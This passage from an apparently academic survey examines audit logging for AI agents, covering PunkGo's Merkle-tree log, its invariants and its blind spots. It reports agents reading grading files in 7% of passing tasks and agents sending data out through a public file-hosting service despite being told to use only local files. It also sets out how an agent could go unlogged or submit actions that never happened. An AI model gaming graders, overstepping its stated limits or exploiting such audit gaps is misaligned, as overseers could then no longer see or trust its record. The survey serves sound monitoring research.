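PunkGo aims to protect the record of the agent's actions. Zhang (2026) argues in *Right to History* that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their hardware, and built PunkGo to provide one. PunkGo's "kernel" is an ordinary program, separate from the operating system's kernel. When an agent submits an action to it, PunkGo checks whether the agent has permission to act on the target, deducts the action from an "energy" budget, and adds an entry to its log.

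PunkGo's log uses a Merkle tree. PunkGo hashes every entry, then combines the hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, so changing an old entry changes the root. To prove that an entry is in a log of 10,000 entries, PunkGo supplies 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. With a hash chain, a verifier would have to go through the entries in order.

Zhang states five invariants, properties that should always hold, and tested each one.

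| Invariant | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Append-only | The log can grow, but existing entries never change | Zhang altered an entry directly in the database, and its proof failed |
| Completeness | Every permitted action with enough energy gets an entry | Of 20 submitted actions, the 15 permitted ones got entries |
| Integrity | The root always matches the current log | A separate program verified ten out of ten proofs |
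| Boundary enforcement | PunkGo never commits an action outside the agent's permissions | All seven permission cases gave the expected result |
| Energy conservation | No agent's energy falls below zero | With 100 units and a cost of 15 per action, the seventh action failed |

Proof sketches that follow the order of PunkGo's steps support the invariants. Zhang leaves machine-checked proofs to future work, so the evidence is weaker than the Coq proofs for Rfblare. The sketch for the append-only invariant assumes that all changes go through PunkGo, and the test shows that a change made by another route is detectable.

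### Acting without submitting

An agent can act without submitting the action to PunkGo. Zhang describes the kernel as a "committer", not an executor. The agent runs a program itself, then submits the exit code and the hashes of the input and output. If the agent reads payroll.txt and submits nothing, the log has no entry for the read, yet the completeness invariant still holds. The agent can also submit an action that never happened, because PunkGo checks that the hashes have the right format but not that they correspond to real files.

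Even an honest agent can leave gaps in the log, because PunkGo checks the agent's budget only after the program has run. Recording a program uses 25 units plus one for every 256 bytes of output. Suppose an agent with 30 units left runs a program that produces 10,000 bytes. Recording it needs 25 + 39 = 64 units, so PunkGo refuses the submission and adds no entry, even though the program ran. PunkGo also keeps no entry for actions outside the agent's permissions, so an investigator can't use its log to find forbidden attempts.

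PunkGo later added an adapter so that the model no longer decides whether to report a tool call. The adapter installs hooks in the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor. These hooks run in the agent framework, not the Linux kernel, and send the details of each tool call to PunkGo. But a shell command is still a single tool call, so PunkGo's log also doesn't record the individual operations the command performs.

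A stricter design could run the tools itself and use a sandbox to stop the agent from acting any other way. It would then mediate every tool call, in Anderson's sense, but an investigator would still need an operating system record to learn what each command did.

PunkGo's protection against tampering is limited too. According to the kernel's documentation, an operator with root access to the database could rebuild the whole tree. The adapter therefore sends the tree's current root to an outside timestamp service, at most once every five minutes by default. A rebuilt tree would conflict with earlier timestamps, but an attacker could still replace entries made since the last timestamp.

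Zhang suggests comparing the declared actions with system calls in future work. That could reveal unsubmitted actions, but it would require linking the two records, which Zhang calls "an independent research problem".

### Sub-agents that share one process

Linking a tool call to a process identifies the responsible sub-agent only if the process belongs to that sub-agent alone. In the one test of ExecWeave with a real agent framework, Wong and Chen ran a group chat in AutoGen. The resulting graph contained three links between agents and processes, all to the same process.

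Suppose A and B run inside one process and use a built-in tool that reads files without starting another program. Even if the kernel records every read, its records show only that the process read notes.txt and payroll.txt. CamFlow gives each thread its own node, but that doesn't help if one thread alternates between A's work and B's. Even if the investigator learns that A read payroll.txt, B could have received the text through the memory it shares with A.

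The framework's log may be able to identify who requested each read. Claude Code includes the sub-agent's ID in the trace of each tool call, and OpenClaw can record which session started a sub-agent. The investigator then uses the kernel's record to establish that the read happened and the framework's log to establish who requested it. If the kernel recorded a read with no corresponding tool call, the framework's log may have a gap, or the framework may have read the file for its own purposes.

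Running each sub-agent in a separate process would let the kernel distinguish them. Bühler and colleagues go further and run each agent in its own virtual machine, so that everything AgentSpy records belongs to one run. They tested this on 77 tasks. Among the tasks where all three attempts passed the tests, the agent had read the grading files in 7% of cases. Their summary connects those files to the run as a whole, so it doesn't identify which sub-agent or tool call read them.

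### Tools that run on a provider's servers

Some tools run on other machines. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* lists several that run on Anthropic's servers, including web search, code execution and connections to remote tool servers. If an agent reads payroll.txt and then uses the code tool, the local kernel can record the read and the connection to Anthropic, but not any process or file on the server. AgentSight could read the request and the reply, but not what the server did between them.

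Claude Code can send a trace identifier with its requests to Anthropic to link the local trace to one on the server. An investigator would still need Anthropic's records to learn what the code on the server did. Even without those records, a complete local record can rule out a flow if it has no path from payroll.txt to any process that contacted Anthropic. If there is a path, the investigator has to assume the tool may have received the text and passed it on.

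Data can also leave the machine and come back. Bühler and colleagues recount a case, disclosed by OpenAI, in which several agents building a spreadsheet together had instructions to use only local files. A fault kept them from reading one another's files, so they passed the spreadsheet through a public file-hosting service. A kernel monitor could record one agent's upload and another's download, but it would have no edge for what happened on the hosting service. *Tether* combines system calls with web proxy logs, which can include the address and contents of each request. If all the agents' traffic had passed through such a proxy, an investigator could have matched the upload to the download.
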